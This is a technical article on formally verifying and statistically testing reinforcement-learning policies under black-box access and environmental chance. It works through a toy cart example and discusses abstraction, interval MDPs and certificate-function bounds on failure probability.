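# Verifying and testing learned policies without the network's weights and in environments with chance

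## What existing methods assume about the policy and its environment

A learned policy is a function that chooses an action from what it observes. The function is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training program tries actions, collects a numerical reward and adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward. Engineers train such policies to steer small robots, drive cars and set the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. Because no programmer wrote the rules the network follows, an engineer who wants to know whether the policy will ever cause a collision has no source code to check, and can examine only the policy's behaviour and, if the owner shares them, the weights.

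Evaluators can verify a policy or test it. To verify it, they try to prove that it meets a stated requirement in every case in some set, usually an infinite one. If the proof fails, they may get a counterexample instead. To test it, they run it on chosen cases and look for failures. Testing also requires a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a test has revealed a fault. Deciding whether a car hit a barrier is easy, but deciding whether it drove worse than it should have is hard, because someone has to say how well it should have driven.

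Much of the published work on verifying and testing learned policies assumes that the evaluator can read the network's weights and that every action in a given state has a single known outcome. Neither assumption holds when a vendor sells a policy as a remote service, which hides the weights, and a customer runs it on a slippery floor, where the same action can have different outcomes.

### Policies, environments and runs

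The policy acts in an environment, which includes everything that turns its action into the next state, such as motors, friction and other traffic. The policy and environment together are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s,a,s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. The next state depends on the current state and action but on nothing earlier. Training also requires a reward function, but an evaluator can mostly ignore it because a requirement such as "do not touch the wall" is about states.

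A run is one execution of the policy in the environment, from a start state to the end. The horizon is the number of steps over which the requirement must hold, and the failure probability is the probability that a run breaks the requirement within the horizon. If every $P(s,a,s')$ is 0 or 1 and the policy is deterministic, each start state has exactly one run, so the failure probability from that state is 0 or 1.

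Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per picture, a policy runs at every step, and its output at one step helps determine its input at the next. Landers and Doryab (2023) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that exactly verifying $t$ consecutive calls of a network with $n$ nodes amounts to verifying one network with $t \cdot n$ nodes, which raises the worst-case work from $2^n$ to $2^{tn}$. Many tools avoid this growth by checking only one call. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. It checks whether a given box of sensor readings contains any reading for which the network picks a forbidden action. This needs no model of the environment, but it does not show whether a run would ever produce that reading, or whether a series of individually acceptable actions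 ends in a crash. Multi-step verification covers whole runs, so it needs some account of the environment.

### What the evaluator can see

"White-box" means having access to a system's internals, and "black-box" means only being able to give it inputs and see its outputs. The terms apply separately to the policy and the environment, so a method can treat one as white-box and the other as black-box.

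Access to the weights gives an evaluator the most information about a policy. With them it can compute what the network does to a whole region of inputs at once, and can take gradients. Access to the action scores gives less. A network that picks from a short list of actions computes a score for each, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action or draws one at random in proportion to the scores. An evaluator that sees the scores can tell a near-tie, such as when a car nearly turned left, from a clear decision, but one that sees only the actions cannot.

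In some industries, testers have actions-only access to a policy for commercial reasons. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators who buy network equipment from several vendors and have to certify the control policies inside it. To protect their intellectual property, the vendors deliver each policy as an opaque executable or a remote interface. The operator can send a state and get back an action, but cannot see the training objective, the architecture or the reward.

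For the environment, the best case is a set of equations that give the next state, or its probabilities, for every state and action. The next best is a simulator that the evaluator can run and reset but whose internals are closed or too messy to analyse. The evaluator needs resets to collect independent runs, and to repeat a run from the same start to see whether it ends differently. The worst case is the live system, which may have no reset and where a failed test breaks something.

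### A cart approaching a wall

A very small example is enough to show where each assumption enters. A cart stands at distance $x$ from a wall. At every step the policy observes $x$ and chooses how far to move forward:

$$u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x - 1.5)$$

ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the policy $u(x)$ is a neural network with two hidden units. It outputs a speed of 0 at distances up to 1, full speed of one unit per step at distances of 3 or more, and an intermediate speed between those distances. The environment is the equation $x' = x - u(x)$, where $x$ is the cart's current distance and $x'$ is its distance after one step. The cart starts at a distance greater than 2 and at most 3, and it fails if $x \le 0$.

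A one-line calculation by hand shows that the cart never comes near 0. Between 1 and 3 the next position is $x' = 0.5x + 0.5$, so $x' - 1 = 0.5(x - 1)$. The cart therefore halves its distance to 1 at every step and never reaches it.

A verifier has to reach the same conclusion mechanically, and the simplest way is interval arithmetic. The verifier passes the whole start region, the interval [2, 3], through the network. The first unit receives values between 0.5 and 1 and outputs them unchanged. The second receives values between −0.5 and 0 and outputs 0. So $u$ lies in [0.5, 1]. In the environment step, the smallest possible $x - u$ is 2 − 1 and the largest is 3 − 0.5, which gives [1, 2.5].

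That answer is correct but loose. It pairs the position 2 with a move of 1, but the policy only moves by 1 when the cart is at 3. An analysis that tracks how $u$ depends on $x$ uses $0.5x + 0.5$ directly and gets the exact interval, [1.5, 2]. Two more naive steps turn [1, 2.5] into [0.25, 2.5] and then [−0.5, 2.5], which contains the wall, so the proof fails even though the cart is safe. The exact analysis gives [1.25, 1.5] and [1.125, 1.25] for the same two steps.

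The intervals are an example of an abstraction, a smaller model that groups states and allows every behaviour of the original system, and possibly others. If the abstraction is safe, the original system is therefore safe too. A bound proved from the model in this way, with no sampling error, is called a sound bound. The additional behaviours can cause false alarms like the one above.

In that calculation, finding the range of $u$ relies on one of the two assumptions, access to the network's weights (0.5, −0.5 and −1.5). An evaluator who can only query the policy can learn that $u(2) = 0.5$, $u(2.5) = 0.75$ and $u(3) = 1$, but more queries like these would not rule out an extreme output at an untested state such as 2.718. Subtracting $u$ from $x$ relies on the other assumption, that one state and one action lead to one next state, and also requires a known equation for that next state.

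The example is too small to show how much computation the method can require. Two ReLU units have four on-off patterns per step, so 20 steps have up to $2^{40}$ patterns, about a trillion. Here the method immediately rules out nearly all of them as impossible, but we can't count on that in a network with hundreds of units.

### When one action has several outcomes

There are three different reasons why the same situation might not lead to the same result, and methods treat them differently.

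Several standard training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and draws from that distribution. The environment may also be stochastic, so that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, each with a fixed probability. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention changing surroundings, noisy sensors and hardware faults as sources of this randomness, and concentrate on the faults. In the third case, non-determinism, several next states are possible but no probabilities are given, so the evaluator assumes the worst of them.

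A common way to handle a stochastic policy is to make it deterministic during evaluation by always taking its most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes earlier work that did this, and Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, did it on a large enough scale to show the consequences.

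They trained 780 networks to drive a Turtlebot, a small research robot, to a target without a map. Each network had two layers of 16 ReLU units. Its inputs were seven laser distance readings plus the angle and distance to the target, and its output was a choice between going forward, turning left and turning right. They trained 260 networks with each of three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept only networks with a success rate of at least 96% in training. Those success rates gave no reason to prefer one network over another.

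The team then used Marabou, a verification engine that reads the weights, to run six checks on each network. Three checks were for collisions. One of these was whether any combination of readings makes the network go forward when an obstacle is less than 18.5 cm straight ahead and there is free space to the sides. The other three checks were for endless turning on the spot. Marabou found collision cases for 752 of the 780 networks, and two networks, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The team also tried some of the failure cases on the physical robot, which collided or looped as predicted.

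This is a strong reason to want the weights. Marabou found 2,126 collision violations. A popular gradient attack, which also uses the weights but only searches locally for bad inputs, found 1,421 of them. It missed about a third, and a search of that kind can never show that there are no violations. Verification also takes much longer when it looks more steps ahead. Single-step queries took seconds, two-step queries took minutes, and twelve-step queries usually took hours. Of all queries, 9.6% reached the 12-hour limit, and all of these were twelve-step queries.

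Reinforce and PPO produce stochastic policies. To compare them with DDQN, Amir and colleagues trained them as usual and then treated them as deterministic. Their appendix says that for a stochastic policy, their approach can detect only that a property *may* be violated, not how likely the violation is. The questions about loops depend most directly on determinism. If the robot turns right, then left, and gets back exactly the readings it started with, a deterministic policy will repeat those turns forever. A policy that chose each of those turns with probability 0.9 could still be bad, but it would not loop forever, and it would have only about a 12% chance of still being in the loop after 20 steps.

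The collision results have a related weakness even where the policy is deterministic. A network counts as violating if one bad reading exists anywhere in the box. The team required "forward" to beat the alternatives by a margin, which removes near-ties, but the margin is in the raw units of each network's output and can't be converted into a frequency. The procedure therefore classifies 778 of the 780 networks as violating and offers little help in choosing the least dangerous of them. Amir and colleagues list probabilistic verification of stochastic policies as future work. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the policy's randomness and uses the network's weights to compute, for each region of states, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action.

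### The cart on a slippery floor

To add chance to the cart's environment, suppose that in each step, independently of the others, the cart slides one extra unit towards the wall with probability 0.01. The policy stays the same, but the environment becomes $x' = x - u(x)$ with probability 0.99 and $x' = x - u(x) - 1$ with probability 0.01.

The cart stays above 1 until its first slide. That slide takes it from $x$ to $0.5x - 0.5$, which is above 0 and at most 1, so it has not failed yet. The policy doesn't move the cart at that distance, so it stays there until a second slide moves it another full unit, to the wall or behind it. The cart therefore fails exactly at its second slide, for any start between 2 and 3 and regardless of when the slides happen.

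An evaluator who treats the slides as non-determinism assumes that they happen whenever they do harm. If the cart starts at 3, it can slide to 1 and then to 0, so the evaluator correctly returns the verdict "unsafe", with those two slides as the counterexample. Any worst-case method would return the same verdict if a slide happened only once in a million steps, even though the probability of two slides in 20 steps would then be about one in five billion.

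With probabilities the question has a numerical answer. Over a horizon of 20 steps, the cart is safe if it slides never or once:

$$\Pr(\text{fail}) = 1 - 0.99^{20} - 20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{19} = 1 - 0.8179 - 0.1652 = 0.0169$$

The failure probability is 1.69%. The middle term is the probability of no slides, and the last term accounts for the 20 places where a single slide could occur.

The cart is unusually kind in allowing a count. The general recipe, which Bacci and Parker state for models of this kind, works backwards from the end. A state that has already failed has failure probability 1. A state that has not failed and has no steps left has failure probability 0. Any other state gets the average of its successors' values with one step fewer to go, each weighted by its probability. For the cart two groups of states suffice. Write $g_k$ for the failure probability with $k$ steps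 left when the cart has slid once, and $f_k$ when it has not slid yet. Then

$$g_k = 0.01 + 0.99\,g_{k-1}, \qquad f_k = 0.01\,g_{k-1} + 0.99\,f_{k-1}, \qquad f_0 = g_0 = 0$$

and after 20 rounds $f_{20}$ comes out at 0.0169 again, while $g_{20}$ is 0.182. With a realistic policy there are infinitely many states and no such convenient grouping, and most of the difficulty lies there.

The kind of random fault can matter as much as its probability. One of the faults that Bacci and Parker consider is a "sticky" action, which sometimes executes twice. If the cart's moves were sticky but it did not slide, a doubled move from any distance between 1 and 3 would land it on exactly 1, where the policy orders no further movement. The failure probability would then be 0 for any probability of sticking. An evaluator therefore needs to know what can go wrong in a step as well as how often it does.

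### The requirement, restated

For a deterministic system, the requirement is that no run fails. On the slippery floor, every policy that approaches the wall violates this requirement, and so does a policy that stands still. The usable version is that the failure probability over the horizon is at most $p$. The cart meets this requirement for $p$ = 2% but not for $p$ = 1%.

If the evaluator can compute or soundly bound the failure probability from a model, nothing more is needed. If the evaluator estimates it from runs, there is a second probability to state, because the runs may have been lucky. Confidence is the probability, over the evaluator's own sampling, that the stated bound is true. In GS and colleagues the evaluator computes an upper bound $\hat p_{\max}$ that satisfies

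$$\Pr(p_{\text{fail}} \le \hat p_{\max}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

and accepts the policy only if $\hat p_{\max}$ is no greater than a threshold fixed by the customer. They give 0.05 as an example of the threshold and 90% as an example of the confidence. It is easy to run the two together. The threshold is about the policy: how often may it fail? Confidence is about the evaluator's procedure: someone who works at 90% confidence will, over a career, publish a false bound in up to one case out of ten. More runs buy more confidence or a tighter bound, and they do nothing to the failure probability itself.

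The requirement must also specify which start states it covers. Bacci and Parker consider the worst start in a region, so their bound holds for every start in it. They also look for the set of all starts whose failure probability stays below a threshold. GS and colleagues draw a new random start for each run, so their bound applies to an average over starts, weighted by how often the evaluator's distribution produces each one.

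For the cart as defined here, the average and worst-case failure probabilities agree, because every start between 2 and 3 gives 1.69%. They differ if one start in a hundred lies between 0 and 1, perhaps because somebody parks carelessly. A single slide from there causes failure, and the failure probability is 18.2%. The average over starts rises to 1.85%, which still meets a 2% requirement, but the probability from the worst start is about nine times that limit. Which figure should matter to a customer depends on whether the careless parking is spread randomly over all users or always happens at the same depot. Sampling estimates the average directly. A claim about the worst start requires either a proof or an assumption about how the failure probability varies between the tested starts.

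A test that checks only safety can favor a policy that does nothing. A policy that leaves the cart where it started fails only at the third slide, which has a probability of 0.10% over 20 steps. This makes it almost 17 times less likely to fail than the policy that reaches the goal. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as failed if it breaks the safety limit *or* does not reach the goal. Their definition is better for a real acceptance test, but the cart example counts only hitting the wall as failure, to keep the arithmetic short.

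### What the published methods need

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023 and records what each one assumes. The table draws on the review for the methods whose access needs differ most. The formal model in the third column is a description of the environment's states and transitions that a program can analyse. In most cases, somebody has to write it by hand.

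| Method | Access to the policy | Access to the environment | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis that keeps splitting the input region (ProVe) | weights | none | the requirement must be a rule about single decisions |
| Policy predicate abstraction | weights | formal model | the user supplies the predicates that group the states |
| Unrolling a network with memory into linear constraints (RNSVerify) | weights | model that is linear or nearly so | bounded horizon |
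| Search guided by neuron coverage (DeepTest) | weights | none, since it tests single images | altered images must keep their meaning |
| Genetic search over recorded episodes | training data | runs of the agent | recombined episodes may be impossible in reality |
| Deep statistical model checking | actions only | formal model that can be executed | – |
| Bayesian optimisation over environment settings | inputs and outputs | simulator, as a black box | bounded length of run |
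| Fuzzing, i.e. random mutation of start situations (MDPFuzz) | inputs and outputs | simulator, as a black box | the user supplies the mutations and the test oracle |

Methods that need less access to the policy tend to need more access to the environment, though not consistently. ProVe needs the network's weights but no environment. Deep statistical model checking, which samples runs and evaluates them statistically, needs only the policy's actions, but it requires the entire MDP. A customer with a vendor's remote interface and a closed simulator can use only the methods in the last two rows of the table, both of which search for failures. If a search finds no failures, it still doesn't give the customer a failure probability to put in a contract.

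Fewer methods handle chance than work without the network's weights. Deep statistical model checking handles it by sampling from an MDP. Policy predicate abstraction was tested on actions with several possible outcomes, but these were modelled as non-determinism, without probabilities. Other papers in the review exclude chance or handle it poorly. One bug-finding method requires a fully specified, deterministic environment. Another first solves the task by systematic search with backtracking, then tests the policy near the dangerous states the search found. Mazouni and colleagues judge that this method would be difficult to apply in a stochastic environment. They list extensions from white-box to black-box settings and from deterministic to stochastic environments as future work.

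Later surveys suggest that this work is unfinished. Marzari and colleagues (2026) write that most methods still assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and only three entries in their table of current tools reason about more than one step. They also ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy together with one environment, or to a set of environments that the evaluator cannot tell apart. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies and listed stochasticity among the four main challenges, because the same test can fail on one run and pass on another, which makes fault detection inconsistent. GS and colleagues drop both assumptions in one procedure, but it requires a simulator that the evaluator can reset to a fresh random start before every run.

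## Adding chance while the network stays readable

The backward calculation from the end of a run gives probabilities, but it needs a finite number of states. An evaluator who has the network's weights and a formal model of the environment can use abstraction to combine it with interval analysis, which handles infinitely many states at once but ignores probabilities. The evaluator sorts the states into finitely many groups, works out how each group can lead to the others, and runs the backward calculation on the groups. Because a group may contain both harmless and dangerous states, the calculation assumes the worst member at every step. The result is a sound upper bound on the failure probability, and how tight it is depends on the grouping.

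### Grouping the cart's positions

Predicate abstraction groups states using predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false of a state, such as $x \le 1$. Two states belong to the same group if every predicate has the same value for both. *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories* (Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, 2007) automated this for probabilistic models that don't include neural networks. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) adds probabilities to policy predicate abstraction, the version for neural policies.

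The coarsest useful abstraction of the cart on the slippery floor has the single predicate $x \le 0$, and therefore two groups, "failed" and "not failed". To find the transitions between them, the evaluator uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The query for one possible transition is whether there is a position $x > 0$ such that the cart is still above 0 if it doesn't slide and at or below 0 if it does:

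$$x > 0, \qquad x - u(x) > 0, \qquad x - u(x) - 1 \le 0$$

There is. At $x = 0.5$ the policy stands still, and a slide takes the cart to −0.5. The solver also finds positions, such as $x = 3$, where both outcomes are safe. It finds none where the cart fails without sliding. The group "not failed" therefore has two possible transitions, a harmless one and one that leads to failure with probability 0.01. The worst case uses the dangerous one in all 20 steps:

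$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 0.182$$

The bound is 18.2%, almost eleven times the true failure probability of 1.69%. It equals $g_{20}$, the failure probability for a cart that has already slid once, because the two groups do not separate carts that have slid from those that have not.

Adding the predicate $x \le 1$ gives three groups: far from the wall ($x > 1$), near it ($0 < x \le 1$) and failed. The solver now finds no single step from the far group that reaches the wall, even with a slide. At worst, a slide there moves the cart to the near group. This gives the same two equations for $f_k$ and $g_k$ as before, so the bound after 20 steps is 1.69%, which is exact.

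The solver's query contains the network's formula and weights, and each ReLU adds two cases that the solver may have to check separately, which matters for larger systems. The query also covers both random outcomes together, so a single position has to produce the whole distribution. If the solver checked each outcome separately, the abstraction could combine the slide from one position with the ordinary move from another. Vinzent and colleagues found that checking whole distributions took little more time than the version without probabilities, presumably because each action has only a few random outcomes.

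### Finding the predicates

A person supplied the predicate $x \le 1$ above. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, a paper from 2000 on systems without chance, describes how to find such predicates automatically. The procedure starts with a coarse abstraction and stops if it is safe. Otherwise the abstraction contains a path to failure, called a counterexample, and the procedure checks whether the real system can follow that path. If it can, the system is unsafe. If not, the counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only because the groups are too coarse, and the procedure adds a predicate that removes it.

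Suppose the customer's limit for the cart is 2%. With the single predicate $x \le 0$, the bound is 18.2%, which exceeds the limit. The abstraction's most probable path to failure is a slide in the first step, but the solver finds no start between 2 and 3 from which that slide reaches the wall. The procedure then computes the weakest precondition, the condition that a position must satisfy before the step for the slide to end in failure, which is $x \le 1$. Adding this predicate lowers the bound to 1.69%, and the procedure reports that the policy is safe.

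With a limit of 1%, the policy is unsafe, but a single failing path can't prove it, as it could in a system without chance. The most probable failure is a slide in each of the first two steps, which has a probability of only 0.0001. A path fails at its second slide, and there are 190 such paths within 20 steps. If the evaluator adds up their probabilities, starting with the most probable, the total passes 1% at the 110th path.

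The paths also have to be possible from the same start state, because the failure probability is defined separately for each start state. The cart meets this requirement easily, since every allowed start can slide in any two steps. In general, though, this requirement is the main reason refinement is harder with chance. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) gives a way to check and repair such sets of paths for probabilistic systems. A neural policy adds new ways for a counterexample to be spurious.

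### Four sources of spurious counterexamples

Vinzent and colleagues distinguish four sources. Either a single path is impossible, or each path in a set is possible but the paths have no common start. In both cases, the cause may be the environment alone or the policy.

The cart example shows why some paths are impossible, assuming its environment permits any move from 0 to 1 and a path records only the groups and the slides. The environment's rules prevent a failure in the first step under any policy, because the cart starts beyond 2, moves at most 1 and slides 1, so it stays above 0. The path with an ordinary first step and a slide in the second is impossible only because of the learned policy, which slows the cart down so that it ends at 0.375. A policy that always drove at full speed would take the cart from 2.5 to 1.5 and then, with the slide, to −0.5.

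The environment's rules give a weakest precondition fairly directly, but the policy's decisions are hard to extract from the network. Vinzent and colleagues therefore use a different repair for a path that only the policy rules out. The abstraction contains the path because a group includes some state, called a witness, in which the policy makes the required decision. They compare the witness with states that the path could actually reach, where the policy decides differently, and add a predicate that separates them. Repeated repairs approximate the boundary at which the network changes its action.

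In another example of the common-start problem, the limit on failure probability is 60% and one group contains two start states, A and B. In the first step, a vehicle goes left or right with a 50% chance of each. A vehicle from A crashes if it goes left, and one from B crashes if it goes right. If the abstraction puts all positions on the left into one group and all positions on the right into another, it contains two paths to a crash, with a total failure probability of 100%. Both paths are real, but no start has both, so the true worst case is 50%, which is within the limit. The policy may be the only thing that prevents a start from having both paths, for example if a vehicle from A could also crash on the right but the policy brakes there.

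Vinzent and colleagues use a MaxSMT solver to find the best common start under the environment's rules. The solver maximizes the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, with path probabilities as the weights. Few MaxSMT solvers support neural networks, so the check that includes the policy is weaker. It takes the set of paths that was best without the policy and tests whether the policy allows all of them from one start. If the policy doesn't, a different subset of paths might still exceed the limit, so the check can miss a real counterexample.

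Missing one slows the algorithm but does not make the final verdict wrong. The algorithm splits the start region between witnesses, such as A and B, and tries again. The state variables are bounded integers, so there are finitely many states and the splitting must eventually stop. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates and that both of its verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", are correct. Their proof does not bound its running time.

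### Results on small networks

The published algorithm does not handle the cart exactly as described here, because it works on integers and its requirement has no time limit. Without a time limit, the cart's failure probability is 1, because a second slide eventually happens. An engineer could round the positions to a grid and add a step counter, but the algorithm would then also need predicates about the counter.

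Vinzent and colleagues tested three kinds of planning task. In Blocksworld, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and the policy fails if too many lie there. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a tile may move to a forbidden position by chance. In Transport, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each verification had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For the main results, they used a version of the algorithm that moves the limit up or down in steps and keeps the predicates it has already found. It produces lower and upper bounds on the failure probability from the worst starting state.

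The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 instances. For a policy that stacked four blocks and had 64 neurons per layer, it took 7,553 seconds to show that the failure probability was between 0.17 and 0.19. A 16-neuron policy for the same task took 18 seconds. When the algorithm ran out of time or memory, it still returned its latest bounds, but on 13 of the 16 unfinished instances the upper bound was still 1, which doesn't limit the failure probability at all.

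The policies were poor. On ten of the 16 finished instances, the algorithm proved a failure probability of at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound on any instance was 0.19. The lower bounds come from paths that the real system can follow, so coarse grouping does not explain the high values. The missing time limit may partly explain them, since a small risk that recurs throughout a run adds up. The experiments don't show whether the method could prove a failure probability below 1%, as a customer might require, for a policy that is actually that good.

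Counterexamples took up much of the time. On eight instances the set of paths grew beyond 10,000, and six of those runs did not finish. Proofs can also take longer when the limit is close to the true failure probability. For a 32-neuron policy with a failure probability between 0.27 and 0.28, proving that it was at most 0.5 took 399 seconds, and proving at most 0.3 took 805 seconds.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the same problems into the input languages of five general probabilistic model checkers, which compute such probabilities but have no special support for neural networks. These ran out of time or memory on every instance except one, which the checker Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new algorithm solved in less than 80. The translations were straightforward, and three of the five checkers could not represent real-valued neurons, so they had to use a rounded version of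 the network. A cleverer encoding might do better, but the comparison shows that an evaluator can't simply run a neural policy through an existing checker.

### Policies that choose at random

Chance can also come from the policy. The algorithm above assumes that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Bacci and Parker made the same assumption in 2020, when they studied actions that sometimes execute twice. They split regions of states until the network provably chose a single action throughout each one. Every state in a region then had the same fault probability, 0.2 in their experiments, so the abstraction was an ordinary MDP with exact probabilities.

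Splitting can't achieve this for a stochastic policy. Its action probabilities usually change a little from state to state, so even a tiny region contains a range of them. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, instead uses an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities, such as [0.2, 0.3], rather than one number.

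The ranges come from the network's action scores. The policy converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of its $m$ actions into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers, finds the lowest and highest value of each action's score over a whole region. Here the whole-number variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each ReLU is off or on. An action's probability rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise, so combining its highest score with the others' lowest scores gives an upper bound on that probability, and combining its lowest with their highest gives a lower bound.

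Bounding each score separately ignores how the scores vary together. Suppose a cart chooses between "go" and "stay", and both scores equal $x$. The policy then chooses each action with probability 0.5 everywhere. But in the region where $x$ is between 1 and 2, each score ranges from 1 to 2, and combining their extremes puts the probability of "go" between 0.27 and 0.73. Halving the region narrows this range to between 0.38 and 0.62. The tool keeps splitting until the widest probability range in each region is below a chosen threshold. It samples 1,000 states per split to find a good place to cut, but the final bounds come from the optimisation, so they contain no sampling error.

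To compute the failure probability, the evaluator assumes that at every step an adversary picks the most harmful probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The result is an upper bound because the adversary could always pick the policy's real probabilities. The proof published with *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets every probability to the upper end of its range at once, and those values can add up to more than 1. Replacing them with the policy's real probabilities fixes that step, and the theorem still holds.

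### Why the bounds loosen over a long horizon

Suppose that the cart's extra unit of movement comes from a stochastic policy instead of the floor, and that its probability varies between 0.01 and 0.02 within each group. The adversary uses 0.02 at every step, even if the policy reaches that value only in a narrow strip that the cart crosses once. If the real probability is 0.01 almost everywhere, the bounds compare with the truth roughly as follows:

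| Horizon | Failure probability at 0.01 per step | Interval MDP bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| 20 steps | 1.69% | 5.99% |

The gap grows from 0.28 to 4.30 percentage points. The three groups of positions are exact here, so the whole gap comes from the ranges.

In most systems the regions add a further error because their shapes also contain states that no run reaches. This error made the interval proof fail for the cart without slides. If any part of a region touches the failure states, the whole region counts as failed. Marzari and colleagues describe how methods that compute reachable sets without probabilities also become more conservative as the horizon grows.

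The experiments in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* show how large the error can be. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing with a paddle, the tool used octagons to prove that the failure probability over 20 steps was 0 from a large set of starts. With rectangles and otherwise the same settings, its upper bound was 0.63. In a task where one car follows another, the bound over seven steps ranged from 0.62 with rectangles, which took 29 minutes, to 0.031 with octagons and a finer splitting, which took 152 minutes. Part of the difference came from a shortcut that saves time but loosens the bound by replacing a new region with an older one that contains it.

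An evaluator can't tell from the 0.63 alone whether the policy is dangerous or the shapes are too coarse. The method has no valid lower bound that would settle the question, whereas Vinzent and colleagues can support a high figure with actual paths. When the interval bound is high, it makes sense to refine the shapes and run the tool again, if there is time. In three hours, the tool could typically check at most about seven steps for the car task and six for balancing a pendulum. Bacci and Parker had also stopped at seven steps in 2020, where their ordinary MDP for a pendulum had about 225,000 abstract states and took roughly 50 minutes.

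The methods cannot be ranked by these horizons because the tasks, networks and requirements differ. Marzari and colleagues note that there are no standard benchmarks for verification over several steps.

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the ranges by changing how the policy learns. They divide the continuous states into finitely many "decision units" before training, and train the network on these units. Every state in a unit then has the same action probabilities, so one query gives the exact values for the whole unit. The verification tool can also reuse the units when it builds the MDP, which keeps the model smaller. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method. The approach helps developers who plan for verification before training, but a customer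 can't apply it to an ordinary policy that a vendor has already trained.

### What the evaluator has to supply

The methods in this section need the network's weights, except for Yang and colleagues' method, which uses specially trained policies. An evaluator who can only query the policy may still be able to build a finite model state by state.

These methods also need a formal model of the environment. Vinzent and colleagues require bounded integer variables and linear updates, and they leave continuous variables to future work. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* handles continuous states and some non-linear motion, but it assumes that the environment itself is deterministic and known. According to the paper, discrete random faults could easily be added. Neither method can use a simulator that can be run but not analysed. Certificate functions bound the failure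 probability without dividing the states into groups, but they still require information about the environment.

Finally, this approach requires knowing the probabilities. The cart's bound of 1.69% is sound for a floor on which it slides in 1% of steps. If it actually slides in 2% of steps, the failure probability is 5.99%, and the proof for the 1% floor does not reveal this. An evaluator who knows only that the rate is between 1% and 2% can put that range into an interval MDP and prove an upper bound of 5.99%, provided that the range is correct. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies interval MDPs whose ranges may come from finite data. When they do, the guarantee is probabilistic because the data may be unrepresentative.

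## Proving a failure bound with a certificate function

An abstraction gives a tight bound only if the evaluator divides the states finely enough. A certificate function avoids the division. It is a function $V$ that gives every state a score for how close the system is to failure. If the score starts low, must be high at failure and rises only slowly on average, few runs can fail. The three conditions are:

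$$V(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every state}, \qquad V(x) \ge 1 \text{ for failed states}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \le V(x) + c \text{ for all other states}$$

Here $x'$ is the random next state and $c$ is the largest average rise in the score allowed per step. Control theorists call such a function a stochastic barrier function.

To get a bound from these conditions, suppose that a run stops changing once it has failed. After $T$ steps the expected score is at most $V(\text{start}) + cT$. Failed runs have a score of at least 1 and no run has a score below 0, so the expected score is also at least the probability of failure. Therefore

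$$\Pr(\text{fail within } T \text{ steps}) \le V(\text{start}) + cT$$

The proof only requires checking one step ahead, so the evaluator never has to compute which states the system can reach after 5 or 20 steps.

### The bound for the cart

For the cart on the slippery floor, let $V$ be 0 at distances above 1, 0.5 at distances above 0 and up to 1, and 1 at failure. A cart far from the wall has a 1% chance of sliding into the near group, which raises its expected score from 0 to 0.005. A cart in the near group has a 1% chance of failing, which raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.505. The expected score therefore rises by at most $c = 0.005$ per step. For a cart that starts far from the wall, the bound on the failure probability over 20 steps is $0 + 20 \times 0.005$, or 10%, while the true probability is 1.69%.

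No other function of the cart's position gives a bound below 10% over 20 steps. A cart near the wall stands still until it slides, so its score must be at least $1 - 100c$. Working back from there gives a score of at least $1 - 200c$ at the start. If $c$ is below 0.005, the bound is at least $1 - 180c$, which is more than 10%. If $c$ is above 0.005, the bound's $20c$ term alone is more than 10%.

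| Horizon | True failure probability | Certificate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.10% | 2.5% |
| 20 steps | 1.69% | 10% |
| 100 steps | 26.4% | 50% |
| 200 steps | 59.5% | 100% |

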